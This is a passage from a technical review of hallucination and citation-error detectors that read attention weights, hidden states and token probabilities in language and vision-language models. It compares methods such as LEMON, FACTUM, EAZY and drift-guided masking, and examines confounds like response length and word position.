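LEMON also uses the probability that the model gave to each token it wrote. Without these probabilities, its average on RAGTruth fell from 69.4% to 65.6%. A transformer trained on the probabilities alone reached 64.5%. This is a fairer comparison than the 59.8% in the table, which uses the raw probabilities without training. Attention therefore adds about five points to a detector trained on the probabilities.

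If labels for the new model are available, LEMON has little advantage over Lookback Lens. With ten labelled examples from that model, a version of LEMON adapted to it scored 2.2 points higher than Lookback Lens, and with more examples the two scored about the same.

LEMON can score a response while the model is writing it. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used it on Llama-2-13B's answers to stop the model when an error seemed likely, setting the threshold so that 90% of the text was still delivered. The hallucination rate in the delivered text fell by more than 43%, and 73% of the responses were delivered in full.

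Monitoring added 6 to 8% to the running time of Llama-2-13B, measured on one example, and little of this came from LEMON itself. Fast implementations of attention never store the weights, so a monitor has to use a slower one or calculate its statistics while attention is being computed. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach. Its software calculates the attention statistics of five published detectors, including Lookback Lens, and adds 16% to the time Qwen3-8B takes to process 2,000 tokens but only 1.4% at 35,000 tokens. Avoiding storage matters for long documents because the weights of a single layer would take up about a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and tens of gigabytes at 16,000 to 32,000.

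### Does the detector need attention to the document?

Some detectors use much less of the attention data. *AggTruth* (2025) uses only attention from generated words to the retrieved passage. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) uses only attention among the generated words. Its detector still had a higher F1 score than Lookback Lens on summaries and on descriptions written from data. The trained detector in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) worked best with attention to only the one to five preceding tokens.

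The document may still affect these scores indirectly, through the hidden states of the response's earlier words. But a detector can evidently reach a high AUROC without measuring attention to the document, so a high AUROC doesn't show that the detector checks whether the model used the source.

Other detectors use a second model's internals instead of the attention of the model that wrote the answer. Volodichev and colleagues have a small model process the document, the question and the finished answer, and train a classifier on its internals. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (2026) takes the same approach with 18 features, including each head's attention to the source. It argues that any transformer's attention will change when it processes a sentence that contradicts its source. These detectors can check answers from commercial models whose internals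 are secret. The second model's attention can help to judge whether the document supports the answer, but it can't show what the first model used.

Attention helps this approach on some datasets. On RAGTruth's questions, adding seven attention features to the hidden states raised the F1 score from 0.56 to 0.64 for the smallest of the four second models and from 0.56 to 0.60 for the largest. It lowered the score from 0.57 to 0.55 for the second largest. On HaluBench, another collection of answers with documents, F1 changed by at most 0.005. Across three datasets and four models, adding attention features significantly improved the detector in 6 of 12 cases and never made it significantly worse.

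### Checking a citation

A correct statement can have a wrong citation. For example, a report might correctly give the standard dose of a medicine as 100 mg but cite a document that says 10 mg. To check a citation, a monitor would have to test whether the cited document supports the statement, and might also have to test whether the model took the statement from that document.

There is little direct evidence that attention identifies which document a model used. *CiteFix* (2025) reports what it calls a toy experiment, in which a small model answered four questions about cricket from a set of documents. Attention peaked where the answers were. *Citation Failure* (2025) combines attention with the model's own citations and a search for similar passages. One of its attention methods learns how much weight to give each head, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did by removing sources and measuring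 the effect. This is the most promising way to find out which document a model used, because removing sources measures their influence directly. In preliminary experiments, the attention methods worked better when they left out the tokens of the model's written reasoning.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, test whether the cited document supports the statement. Two Llama models wrote reports from up to 15 documents, and a larger model judged each citation. FACTUM calculates four scores at the citation number:

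- how similar the citation's hidden state is to those of the document tokens, weighted by attention
- how much attention goes to the first token of the input, an attention sink
- how large a change the feed-forward network makes to the hidden state (this is the part of each layer that processes tokens separately and is thought to store much of the model's knowledge)
- how closely that change points in the same direction as the change from attention.

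For the eight-billion-parameter model, the best classifier had an AUROC of 73.7%. It caught 69% of the wrong citations, and 33% of the citations it flagged were wrong. About 19% of all citations were wrong, so a flagged citation was less than twice as likely to be wrong as citations overall. An untrained score based only on the model's token probabilities reached an AUROC of 67%.

In the three-billion-parameter model, similarity to the attended document text was higher for correct citations, as expected. In the larger model, it was higher, lower or no different depending on the classifier, because each classifier used a different summary of the heads. The result for the attention sink was more consistent, with correct citations showing more attention to it in both models. Attention to the sink leaves less for everything else, so it is risky to treat less attention to the documents as a warning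 sign.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (2025) examines answers drawn from networks of linked facts. It associates hallucinations with attention that concentrates too heavily on the shortest chain of facts, and with feed-forward activity that drifts away from the retrieved material. The attention finding contradicts the rule used by several caption detectors, which treat scattered attention as the warning sign.

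### Length, wording and position

Longer responses are more likely to contain a hallucination. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues measured this on RAGTruth in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). Among Llama-2-13B's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth and 85% of the longest fifth contained a hallucination. Length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 75%, compared with 69% for an attention score that adds up contributions from every token. Across the study's models and tasks, the rank correlation between that score and length averaged 0.61.

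Length doesn't fully explain the attention score. Among responses of similar length, length was barely better than guessing, with an average AUROC of 54 to 57%. For Llama-2-13B, the attention score's AUROC rose from 50% in the shortest fifth of responses to 77% in the longest. Mistral-7B showed no such trend.

Longer responses can be more likely to contain a hallucination even if their later words are no more likely to be wrong. If each sentence independently had a 10% chance of containing an error, 27% of three-sentence responses and 85% of 18-sentence responses would contain at least one.

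The wording of an answer can also reveal whether it is hallucinated. On the original HaluBench, Volodichev and colleagues found that a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached an AUROC of 84% from the answer alone. They filtered the data before testing their own detectors, since a detector could score well on the unfiltered data without comparing the answer to its source.

For captions, Chen and colleagues found that position alone rivals attention. The closest parallel here is the position of a word or sentence within the response. Nobody appears to have compared position with attention for Lookback Lens, LEMON or FACTUM. Position can affect the lookback ratio even though the ratio uses averages. Suppose a head always gives 0.7 of its attention to a 700-token prompt and 0.3 to the last few words of the response. Its lookback ratio is 0.03 after 10 tokens and 0.23 after 90, regardless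 of the content. A classifier with a thousand heads could learn position from heads like this one.

In LEMON, the transformer that passes information along the sequence receives each window's position explicitly. Removing that transformer lowered the average AUROC only from 69.4% to 68.9%, so LEMON doesn't need this position information. It could still infer position from the links to earlier windows, because later windows have more text before them to link to.

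FACTUM's most consistent signal might also depend on position. In captions, attention to the first token tends to fall as the text gets longer. Dassen and colleagues expect citations to become less reliable as a report goes on. If they do, attention to the first token would be lower for wrong citations simply because they tend to come later. Comparing correct and wrong citations at similar positions would show how much of the signal remains.

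## Can a model attend to the right region and still describe it wrongly?

A model might attend to the total on a photographed receipt and still give the wrong amount. A monitor that checks only where the model attends would accept that answer. Researchers can look for such cases in images where people have marked the evidence for each answer.

### Wrong answers with the evidence in view

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used VisualCOT, a set of questions about images in which annotators drew boxes around the evidence. Their main tests used infographics, scanned documents, receipts and photographs containing text. For each layer, they compared the average attention to image tokens inside and outside the boxes, separately for right and wrong answers.

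The first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image. Deeper layers, from roughly the sixteenth on, concentrated on small regions that usually matched the marked evidence. Liu and colleagues measured this match with AUROC, the chance that a random patch of evidence gets more attention than a random patch elsewhere. On 100 questions, AUROC averaged 84% over all layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and 92% over the best four. For Gemma-3-27B, a larger model from Google, it was 69% over all layers and 85% over the best layers.

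Attention in the deeper layers favoured the evidence even when the answer was wrong. The paper gives examples of three kinds of error. In the first, the model refuses to answer although the evidence is there. In the second, it invents content, adding "nano receiver" to the brand name "Logitech", probably because the two often appear together in training data. In the third, the answer is only partly right. The refusals may be partly due to the prompt, which told the model to say that it could not answer if the image held no evidence. The comparison uses averages, so it doesn't give the share of wrong answers in which the model attended to the right place.

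To see whether the models could make better use of this evidence, Liu and colleagues darkened the rest of the image. They averaged the attention of the best layers, smoothed it into a score e between 0 and 1 for each part of the image, and multiplied that part's brightness by 0.5 + 0.5e. A part with a score of 1 kept its full brightness, and one with a score of 0 lost half. The models then answered again from the edited image. Across eight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by an average of 5.67 points. The F1 score, which gives credit for partly matching answers, rose by 6.83 points.

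The largest gain in exact matches, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is little evidence about that model's own attention. Extracting attention weights from the LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models took too much memory, so their masks came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention. The four models with masks from their own attention gained 5.5 points on average. The new prompt also included an instruction to use only words from the picture, especially highlighted ones. Most answers in these datasets are words in the picture, so that instruction may account for some of the gain.

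Newer models show the same pattern when they read whole pages of text. In *Magnifying What Matters*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned passages from HotpotQA, a set of questions with marked supporting evidence, into images. Four models gave the evidence and other text about equal attention in the first half of their layers. From the middle layers on, they gave the evidence much more, and nearly as much when they answered wrongly as when they answered correctly. This small difference in attention to the evidence between right and wrong answers was clearest in two related models, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph.

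Zeng and colleagues then enlarged the letters of the marked evidence by half and asked Qwen3-VL-8B the same 1,000 questions again. Its accuracy rose from 31.5% to 47.9%, as 219 of the 685 wrong answers became right and 55 of the 315 right answers became wrong. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model often finds the evidence without using it. But larger letters are also easier to read and take up more image tokens, so some of the original errors may have been misreadings. Under either explanation, the model sometimes attended to the right line and still answered wrongly.

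### When memory overrides the image

A model can also attend to an unusual detail and still give the usual answer. In *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (2025), Vo, Dang and colleagues altered images of familiar things, for example by adding a fifth leg to a dog or a fifth circle to the Audi logo, and asked models to count. Five commercial models from 2025 correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images, but only 17% of the questions about altered images. For animals with an extra leg, they were right 2% of the time. People who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time, so the extra leg was easy to see.

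Vo and colleagues mapped attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, by overlaying the last layer's attention from the answer to the image as a heat map. When given an Audi logo altered to have five circles, the model attended strongly to all five but answered "4". They show similar cases with three-legged birds, altered flags and patterned grids. These are selected examples, and they don't report how often the pattern occurs. The heat maps also don't show whether the attended details influenced the answer.

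An experiment on another small model, LLaVA-OneVision, suggests that the information about the legs was available. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell four-legged from five-legged animals using the model's internal vectors. The probe was right 95% of the time on the image encoder's output and 89% on the last layer of the language model. The model's own answers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and it answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals. An image editor had added the extra legs and could have left other traces, which may have helped the probe.

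Other parts of the image can contribute to the wrong answer. When Vo and colleagues removed or changed the backgrounds, the five commercial models' average accuracy rose from 17% to 38%. Familiar backgrounds apparently made the models more likely to give the remembered answer. A heat map centred on the legs would not show this influence.

### The shape of attention

In *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026) tested the common belief that an answer is more trustworthy when the attention is sharply focused. They used LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and PaliGemma-3B. For each layer, they averaged the attention to the image over all heads and all answer tokens, then calculated two measures of its shape.

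The first is the entropy over patches. The second measures fragmentation by counting the separate groups formed by the patches with the strongest attention, then subtracting one. A single group on the oven gives a score of 0, and adding another group on the sink raises it to 1.

Neither fragmentation nor entropy predicted whether an answer was right. Over 3,090 questions, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for fragmentation (95% CI −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy (95% CI −0.047 to 0.024), so anything beyond a very weak linear relationship is unlikely. A classifier trained on 11 attention features, including combinations of these measures, was only 52 to 55% accurate.

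Yet the attended patches mattered to the models' answers. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 points for PaliGemma. Mann and colleagues report no comparison with masking a random 30%, so part of the drop may come from losing that much of the image.

They also compared attention with other possible warning signs on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present. The table gives each sign's AUROC, in percent, for predicting whether the answer is right.

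| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of attention | 50.3 | 50.5 | 50.1 |
| Probability of the answer | 54.1 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 78.2 | 80.8 | 79.3 |
| Hidden state at the best layer | 95.6 | 73.8 | 97.1 |

For LLaVA, Mann and colleagues also trained a network on the complete attention maps of all 32 layers, and it reached 72.5%, so the maps contain information about correctness that entropy and fragmentation miss. Attention could probably predict correctness better than this network did. The network had 18,432 inputs and, if the split was the same as for the hidden-state probes, only about 600 training examples. Averaging the heads also discards information, as the tests by Wang, Jin and colleagues showed.

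The advantage of hidden states depends on the layer, the model and the task. On POPE, a linear probe on LLaVA's final hidden state reached only 62%, lower than the network trained on attention maps. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for the same three models on general questions about photographs and questions about text in images. On these questions, the hidden-state probes reached 72 to 85%, but the probability of the answer was a better predictor than the probes in three of the six comparisons.

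Hidden states also did better than attention at predicting whether four models would correctly answer factual questions about pictured people, places and species they had recognised (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026, *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*). Hidden states near the end of the prompt gave an AUPRC of 63%, compared with 51% for attention and 30% for guessing. The test used only attention between nearby prompt tokens, so the result has no bearing on where in the image a model attends.

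Repeated sampling needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes ten runs instead of one. In tests by Mann and colleagues, when all ten of a model's answers agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Agreement is much less useful when an error comes from memory. Vo and colleagues ran two commercial models five times on their altered images. On average, 93% of the answers to a question matched the most common answer, but only 18% of all answers were right.

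### How attention can be necessary and still uninformative

Whether an answer is right depends on where a head attends, what information it takes from there, and what the rest of the model adds.

Suppose a model outputs "yes" or "no" to whether an animal has four legs, depending on whether a score is positive or negative. One head gives 0.6 of its attention to the legs. If there are five legs, the value vector (here a single number) is −1, so the head adds −0.6 to the score. Other parts of the model add an amount based on what it has learned about such animals, which is +1.0 for a dog and +0.2 for an unfamiliar animal.

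| | Five-legged dog | Five-legged unfamiliar animal |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to the legs | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Contribution from the legs | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Contribution from memory | +1.0 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.4, "yes" (wrong) | −0.4, "no" (right) |
| Total with the legs masked | +1.0, "yes" (wrong) | +0.2, "yes" (wrong) |

Masking the legs lowers accuracy from one in two to zero, so the model needs to attend to them to answer correctly. But its attention to the legs is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so no threshold on that attention could separate the two.

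Measurements partly support this account. Mann and colleagues used the logit lens to track the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer from layer to layer. At the layer where image information affected the answer most, the feed-forward networks accounted for 82% of the growth in this lead in LLaVA, 68% in Qwen2-VL and 48% in PaliGemma. Much of the processing that favours the right answer therefore happens after attention has moved the information. In PaliGemma, however, attention contributed about as much as the feed-forward networks.

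### How far the null result reaches

The near-zero correlations concern the shape of attention, so they don't show that its location is uninformative. If a model has to say whether there is a microwave on the counter, its attention can have the same entropy and fragmentation whether it is focused on the counter or on a window. A monitor that was also given the relevant region could tell the two cases apart.

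Liu et al. and Zeng et al. tested where models attended and found that it differed little between right and wrong answers. But their questions depend on evidence that a person can mark in the image. If a model hallucinates a microwave, there is no microwave to draw a box around, so a monitor can't check whether the model attended to the right region. It could check whether the attended region contains something else, but that requires more than the attention weights.

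Most of the 3,090 questions also had very short answers. A thousand were yes-or-no questions from POPE, 2,000 concerned counting or spatial relations, and only 90 were open-ended. For a yes-or-no question, focused attention may be appropriate when the answer is "yes" but not when it is "no". A model can confirm that a kitchen has a microwave by finding one region, but it may have to check the whole kitchen to rule one out. Entropy might then partly indicate whether the model says "yes" or "no", regardless of which is right.

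This could help reconcile the result with Li and colleagues' finding that attention is more diffuse for hallucinated words in captions. The word "microwave" names an object that should occupy a particular place in the image if it is there, while "no" doesn't name an object. Averaging attention over several answer tokens could also hide a difference at the one word that matters.

Hallucinated words could also have more diffuse attention because they tend to come late in a caption, when attention may be more diffuse for every word. Short answers largely remove this difference in position. Until someone compares the spread of attention for real and hallucinated objects at the same position, diffuse attention is weak evidence that the object's absence causes the spread.

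Mann and colleagues studied three older models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Their result may not hold for the largest current models, whose weights outside researchers usually can't inspect. The weaker claim, that a model can attend to the evidence and still be wrong, has broader support, since Liu and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters.

### False alarms and misses

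A monitor that treats scattered attention as a warning sign will flag some correct answers and miss some wrong ones. Mann and colleagues inspected a sample of LLaVA's answers and found scattered attention in about 22% of the correct ones. Most of these answered questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy, where scattered attention makes sense. In about 15% of the failures they examined, attention was focused on exactly the relevant object. In one, the model attended only to a chair but answered that there was no chair.

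Suppose scattered attention predicts errors no better than guessing, and 700 of 1,000 answers are right. A monitor that flags the 22% of answers with the most scattered attention would flag about 154 right answers and 66 wrong ones. Only 30% of its alarms would be correct, and it would miss 234 of the 300 errors. Flagging more answers would catch more errors, but the share of right answers flagged would rise just as much.

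A monitor that checks whether attention falls on the relevant region would avoid some of these false alarms, but it would still miss the error on the altered Audi logo. The attention covered all five circles, but the model gave the wrong number. To catch that error, the monitor would have to work out what the attended region contains and compare that with the answer.

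## What does checking the content of the attended regions add?

A monitor that only measures how much attention goes to the image treats a patch of wall the same as a microwave. Wang and colleagues built a detector that also checks what the attended patches contain. It translates the patches into words and raises an alarm if none of them matches the word in the caption.

### The same amount of attention

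Wang and colleagues first tracked attention through the layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B while it described 500 COCO photographs. In the first two layers, object words attended strongly to both the image and the text. They attended mostly to the text in layers 3 to 19 and mostly to the image in layers 20 to 27, and the image's share fell again in the last few layers. Wang and colleagues found that words for real and hallucinated objects attended to the image by similar amounts in layers 20 to 27 of this model and in the later layers of LLaVA-1.5-13B, Shikra-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

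Jiang and colleagues found more attention to the image for real objects, but they used layers 5 to 18, which all fall in the stage where text dominates. The choice of layers therefore explains part of the disagreement, and position and repeated mentions also contribute.

### Translating the attended patches

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix W to the hidden state h_i of an image token and takes the most probable word:

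$$v_i = \arg\max_{v} \, [\text{softmax}(W h_i)]_v$$

The detector first keeps only nouns that give more than 0.15 of their attention to the image in layers 20 to 27. It then translates the three image tokens with the most attention and compares the results with the noun. Synonyms and word fragments count as matches. In one caption, the most-attended patches for a real "suitcase" translated into "suit" and "lug". Those for a hallucinated "handbag" showed folds of clothing and translated into "bottle", and those for a hallucinated "microwave" translated into "vent".

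The table compares the consistency check with three earlier detectors on LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions. Precision is the share of flagged words that are hallucinated, and recall is the share of hallucinated words that the detector flags.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the output | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Internal Confidence | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| SVAR, layers 5 to 18 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
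| Logit-lens consistency check | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

Increasing the number of patches checked from one to five raised the share of alarms that were right from 59% to 81%, but lowered the share of hallucinated words caught from 85% to 67%. Each extra patch is another chance to find a match, so fewer words are flagged. Wang and colleagues appear to have chosen three patches using the same captions as in their main comparison, so the F1 score of 0.79 may be slightly optimistic. With two or four patches it was 0.75 or 0.76.

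The consistency check's precision may also be lower in ordinary use, because the test may have contained an unusually large share of hallucinated words. About 20% of the words are usually hallucinated with this model, and at that rate the uncertainty score's precision of 0.60 would be surprisingly good. If half the words in the test were hallucinated, the consistency check wrongly flagged about 22% of the real objects. With the same error rates but only 20% of the words hallucinated, slightly fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

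Like the consistency check, Internal Confidence uses the logit lens, but it searches all the image tokens in every layer for the word. The consistency check does better while reading only three tokens, but the two detectors also use different layers and treat synonyms differently, so the improvement can't be credited to attention alone. Testing a version that translates every patch in layers 20 to 27 would help isolate the effect of attention. If the photograph contains a microwave, finding it in any patch is enough to confirm the caption. Attention is needed only to check whether the model used that patch when it wrote the word.

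Position in the caption probably affects this check less than it affects SVAR. The image tokens come before the caption, so their translations don't change as the caption grows. Position can only change which three tokens the check selects. Nobody appears to have tested this, or repeated the blank-image control on the consistency check.

The check depends on how well the logit lens works. The check's F1 score fell to 0.76 on LLaVA-1.5-13B, 0.72 on Shikra and 0.70 on Qwen2-VL, where the lens gave meaningful words only in the last one or two layers. Wang and colleagues also warn that the selected tokens may include attention sinks. The check applies only to objects. On the altered Audi logo, the lens might correctly translate the patches at each circle, but the translations would not give the number of circles.

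### Comparing the word with the patches directly

Nguyen and colleagues avoid the translation step. In each layer, they calculate the cosine similarity between the word's hidden state h and every patch's hidden state v_p, and average the k patches with the highest values (by default, the top 5%):

$$C = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{p \in \text{top } k} \frac{h \cdot v_p}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v_p \rVert}$$

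A high similarity means that some part of the image has a representation close to the word's. A trained classifier combines this similarity with the Attention Dispersion Score, which measures how widely attention spreads. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers, so the classifier receives 64 numbers for each word, two per layer.

On object words in COCO captions, the detector's AUROC was 88% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 94% for both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL-2.5-8B. A separate comparison gives the AUROC of each part, in percent:

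| Information used | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of attention | 86 | 93 | 90 |
| Similarity to patches | 84 | 93 | 93 |
| Both | 92 | 95 | 94 |

Adding attention to similarity improves the result by eight points on LLaVA but only one or two on the newer models. The detector also doesn't strictly check the content of the attended region, because the patches most similar to a word need not be the ones that receive the most attention. For example, the attention for "microwave" might fall mostly on the counter while the most similar patch is the oven's glass door.

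It did worse on yes-or-no questions from POPE, with an AUROC of 75% for LLaVA. Nguyen and colleagues don't compare it with word position as a baseline either. Position could matter, since Chen and colleagues found that it explained much of the score of GLSim, a similar detector.

Nguyen and colleagues find that attention is scattered for hallucinated words, while Wang and colleagues show that it converges on specific regions. *EAZY* (Che, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in layer 15 of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Attention from the hallucinated word "apples" spread over papayas and kiwis, while attention from the hallucinated phrase "baseball glove" fell entirely on a baseball.

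### Removing what the model attended to

After an alarm, Wang and colleagues use their masking test to find the likely cause. If a word disappears in the test, they attribute it to an ambiguous region, and if it persists, they attribute it to expectation.

For errors of expectation, the attended patches often translated correctly, so Wang and colleagues tried replacing the model's prediction at the hallucinated word with the translation of the most-attended patch. In the kitchen whose "microwave" patches translated to "vent", the new caption listed "a ventilation system" instead. The method worked best when it discarded the model's own prediction completely, so the patch contained useful information that the model hadn't used. But the translations can be crude. One corrected caption mentioned two "Hinweis signs", using a German word for a notice.

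EAZY detects invented objects by removing image tokens and checking whether the objects disappear from the description. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a fruit stand and invented apples and oranges. Che and colleagues zeroed out the 14 image tokens that received the most attention from the invented words. The new description no longer included apples or oranges, but it did mention kiwis, which were in the image. Zeroing out just three of those tokens, all on a papaya, had the same effect.

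Che and colleagues repeated the test on 200 COCO photographs chosen because the model reliably hallucinated on them. Removing the five most-attended image tokens for each hallucinated object eliminated 74% of these objects. Removing eight eliminated about 80% of hallucinated objects and about 10% of real ones. When they used EAZY to correct ordinary captions, it removed an average of nine of LLaVA-1.5's 576 image tokens, and the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 49.6% to 38.8%.

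As a detector, EAZY flags any object that disappears from the new description. It classified 79% of objects correctly for LLaVA-1.5, 72% for LLaVA-NeXT and 69% for Shikra. The reported figures for LLaVA-1.5 imply that it caught about 74% of hallucinated objects and wrongly flagged about 17% of real ones. But 46% of the objects it classified were hallucinated. If only 20% had been, about half of the objects it flagged would have been real.

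The real objects that EAZY wrongly flags tend to be small or at the edge of the photograph. In one failure, removing a few image tokens erased a small ball. In another, the object was a microwave partly outside the frame. The model splits "microwave" into three text tokens, and EAZY removed the most-attended patches for each.

A word may disappear when patches are removed even if those patches didn't cause the model to produce it. Che and colleagues also added noise to whole photographs until little of the content was visible, and counted only 20% of hallucinated objects as persisting. They conclude that misleading visual features cause most hallucinations. But the result also suggests that many hallucinated objects disappear after any large change to the image. Neither team compares its method with removing the same number of patches at random, so part of the effect may not depend on which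 patches are removed.

### When a fall in probability counts as good news

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*, also mask attended regions, but they keep the caption prefix fixed and measure how the probability of the word changes. They first choose the layer that decides where to mask. For each layer i, they calculate how much the distribution of attention over the image tokens differs from the previous layer's:

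$$K_i = \sum_x p_i(x) \log \frac{p_i(x)}{p_{i-1}(x)}$$

They call this difference "drift". They find the layer with the largest drift, take the attention map from the layer just before it, and grey out the 30% of the image with the most attention. The model then processes the altered photograph and the prefix again. If the probability of "oven" falls by 0.4, from 0.6 to 0.2, Wen and colleagues take this as evidence that the word depends on the image. A small change suggests a hallucination.

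EAZY appears to follow the opposite rule, treating a word that disappears as hallucinated. The size of the mask can explain why both rules sometimes work. Removing five tokens leaves most of a large oven visible, while covering 30% of the image may hide it completely. The table lists the expected results for four kinds of word.

| Word | A few tokens removed | 30% of the image masked |
|---|---|---|
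| Large real object | Stays | Probability falls |
| Small real object | Disappears | Probability falls |
| Hallucination from an ambiguous region | Disappears | Probability falls |
| Hallucination from habit | Stays | Probability hardly changes |

Small real objects and hallucinations from ambiguous regions behave the same way under both tests, because the word depends on a few patches in either case. Masking can't show whether those patches contain the object. Another problem is that the prefix is fixed, so after "a kitchen with an oven, a sink, a refrigerator and a", the word "microwave" may remain likely even when the mask hides a real microwave.

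Wen and colleagues give a small neural network both the fall in probability and the drift between every pair of neighbouring layers. The table gives the AUROC in percent on COCO captions. The first row is a separate baseline that uses the word's original probability without masking.

| Information used | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL-2.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability only | 71.5 | 63.6 | 61.8 |
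| Probabilities before and after masking | 72.8 | 66.1 | 57.8 |
| Drift only | 85.7 | 80.3 | 86.3 |
| Drift and both probabilities | 87.4 | 82.6 | 87.1 |

Masking adds little to the original probability, and on InternVL it makes the result worse. Adding both probabilities to drift improves on drift alone by only 0.8 to 2.3 points. Most of the detector's performance therefore comes from how attention moves between layers, which doesn't show what the attended region contains. This movement might also depend on a word's position, which Wen and colleagues don't test. They find that masking the most-attended region works better than masking a random, central or little-attended one, so using attention to choose the region helps somewhat.

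The detector also covers attributes and relations. On questions from AMBER, another benchmark, its AUROC with Qwen2.5-VL was 87% for objects, 81% for attributes and 73% for relations. Its scores dropped by 4 to 10 points when Wen and colleagues trained it on POPE and tested it on Pascal VOC, or the reverse.

### Detectors that need no attention map

Mann and colleagues found that hidden states could predict wrong answers far better than the shape of attention could. In *HALP*, Kogilathota, E G and colleagues (2026) tried to predict hallucinations before the model writes its first word. They gave eight vision-language models 10,000 questions about images and trained small classifiers on three kinds of internal state. The first was the average output of the image encoder, before the language model receives it. The other two were the language model's hidden states at the last image token and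 at the last token of the question.

The classifier worked best on the last token of the question. In the final layer, the AUROC was between 90 and 93% for seven of the eight models and 61% for FastVLM-7B. The average was 69% for each of the other two inputs, the image encoder's output and the last image token. The classifier takes 10 to 15 milliseconds, which Kogilathota and colleagues estimate is less than 1% of the time needed to generate a 100-token answer.

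These scores may partly reflect which questions are difficult. The classifier for the image encoder never receives the question, so it can only learn which images tend to lead to errors, yet it reached 79% on Qwen2.5-VL. On the same model, the last question token already gave 86% in the first layer, where the language model has done little processing of the image. Error rates ranged from about 6% to 47% across subject areas, so recognising the kind of question would help a classifier predict errors. Differences between subject areas can't fully explain the scores, because the AUROC was still about 86% within the two largest areas. It was 69% for questions about identity and general knowledge, and 46% for those about video and the order of events.

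HALP gives one score for the whole answer. The score might indicate that a description of the kitchen is likely to contain an error, but it can't show that "microwave" is the wrong word or which region a person should inspect.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VIB-Probe*, use the outputs of the attention heads, meaning the weighted sums of value vectors, instead of the weights. These outputs include what a head took from each token as well as where it attended. A seven-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 model has 1,024 heads with 128 numbers each, or 131,072 numbers per word. To keep the classifier from learning irrelevant details, VIB-Probe compresses them into a short vector z and trains with the loss

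$$\text{prediction error} + \beta \, \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid v) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where v is the full set of head outputs. The second term penalises information that z retains about v, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The classifier can reduce the total only by keeping information that helps it predict hallucinations.

Zhang and colleagues compared VIB-Probe with DHCP, a classifier trained on attention maps. The table gives the average AUROC over four models, in percent.

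| Test | Attention maps (DHCP) | Head outputs (VIB-Probe) |
|---|---|---|
| POPE questions | 95.1 | 95.9 |
| AMBER questions | 83.7 | 84.5 |
| M-HalDetect descriptions | 84.8 | 86.7 |
| COCO captions | 73.0 | 75.0 |

Using the outputs improves the result by only one or two points. Value vectors seem to add little to hallucination detection once a trained classifier has detailed attention maps, even though they matter for measuring a token's influence.

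### What each check costs

The checks differ more clearly in cost than in accuracy, since the studies used different labels, models and measures.

| Check | Trained on labelled examples | Extra runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit-lens consistency | No | None for an alarm; one new caption to find the cause |
| Patch-level grounding | Yes | None |
| Drift-guided masking | Yes | One pass per object word |
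| EAZY | No | One new caption per object, or one for all objects together |
| HALP | Yes | None |
| VIB-Probe | Yes | None |

For a caption with four objects, drift-guided masking processes four altered photographs, but it only needs the probability of one word for each. EAZY's more thorough version writes four complete captions. EAZY can also write a single caption with the patches for all four objects removed, but then removing one object's patches may affect another object. An operator could reduce this computation by running the consistency check on every word and using masking only when the check flags a word.

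### Errors that all the checks share

All these checks use the model's own representation of the photograph. If the image encoder represents a papaya as an apple, the translation can agree with the false caption. Che and colleagues found such a case in the fruit stand photograph, where applying the logit lens to the three tokens on the papaya gave "apple" and "orange". The consistency check would probably have accepted both words. Covering the papaya would probably have made "apple" less likely, which drift-guided masking counts as evidence for the word. EAZY detected the error because removing the tokens changed the description, but it would miss many errors of habit that the consistency check can detect.

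The language model receives the photograph only through the encoder's output. If the encoder produced exactly the same output for a papaya and an apple, then with the same text, all the attention weights, hidden states and word probabilities would be identical, and no detector that reads only the language model's internals could distinguish the two. Real outputs are rarely identical, so a trained detector may find small differences. Masking the photograph itself might also reveal a difference, because the encoder has to process a new image, but it could make the same mistake again.

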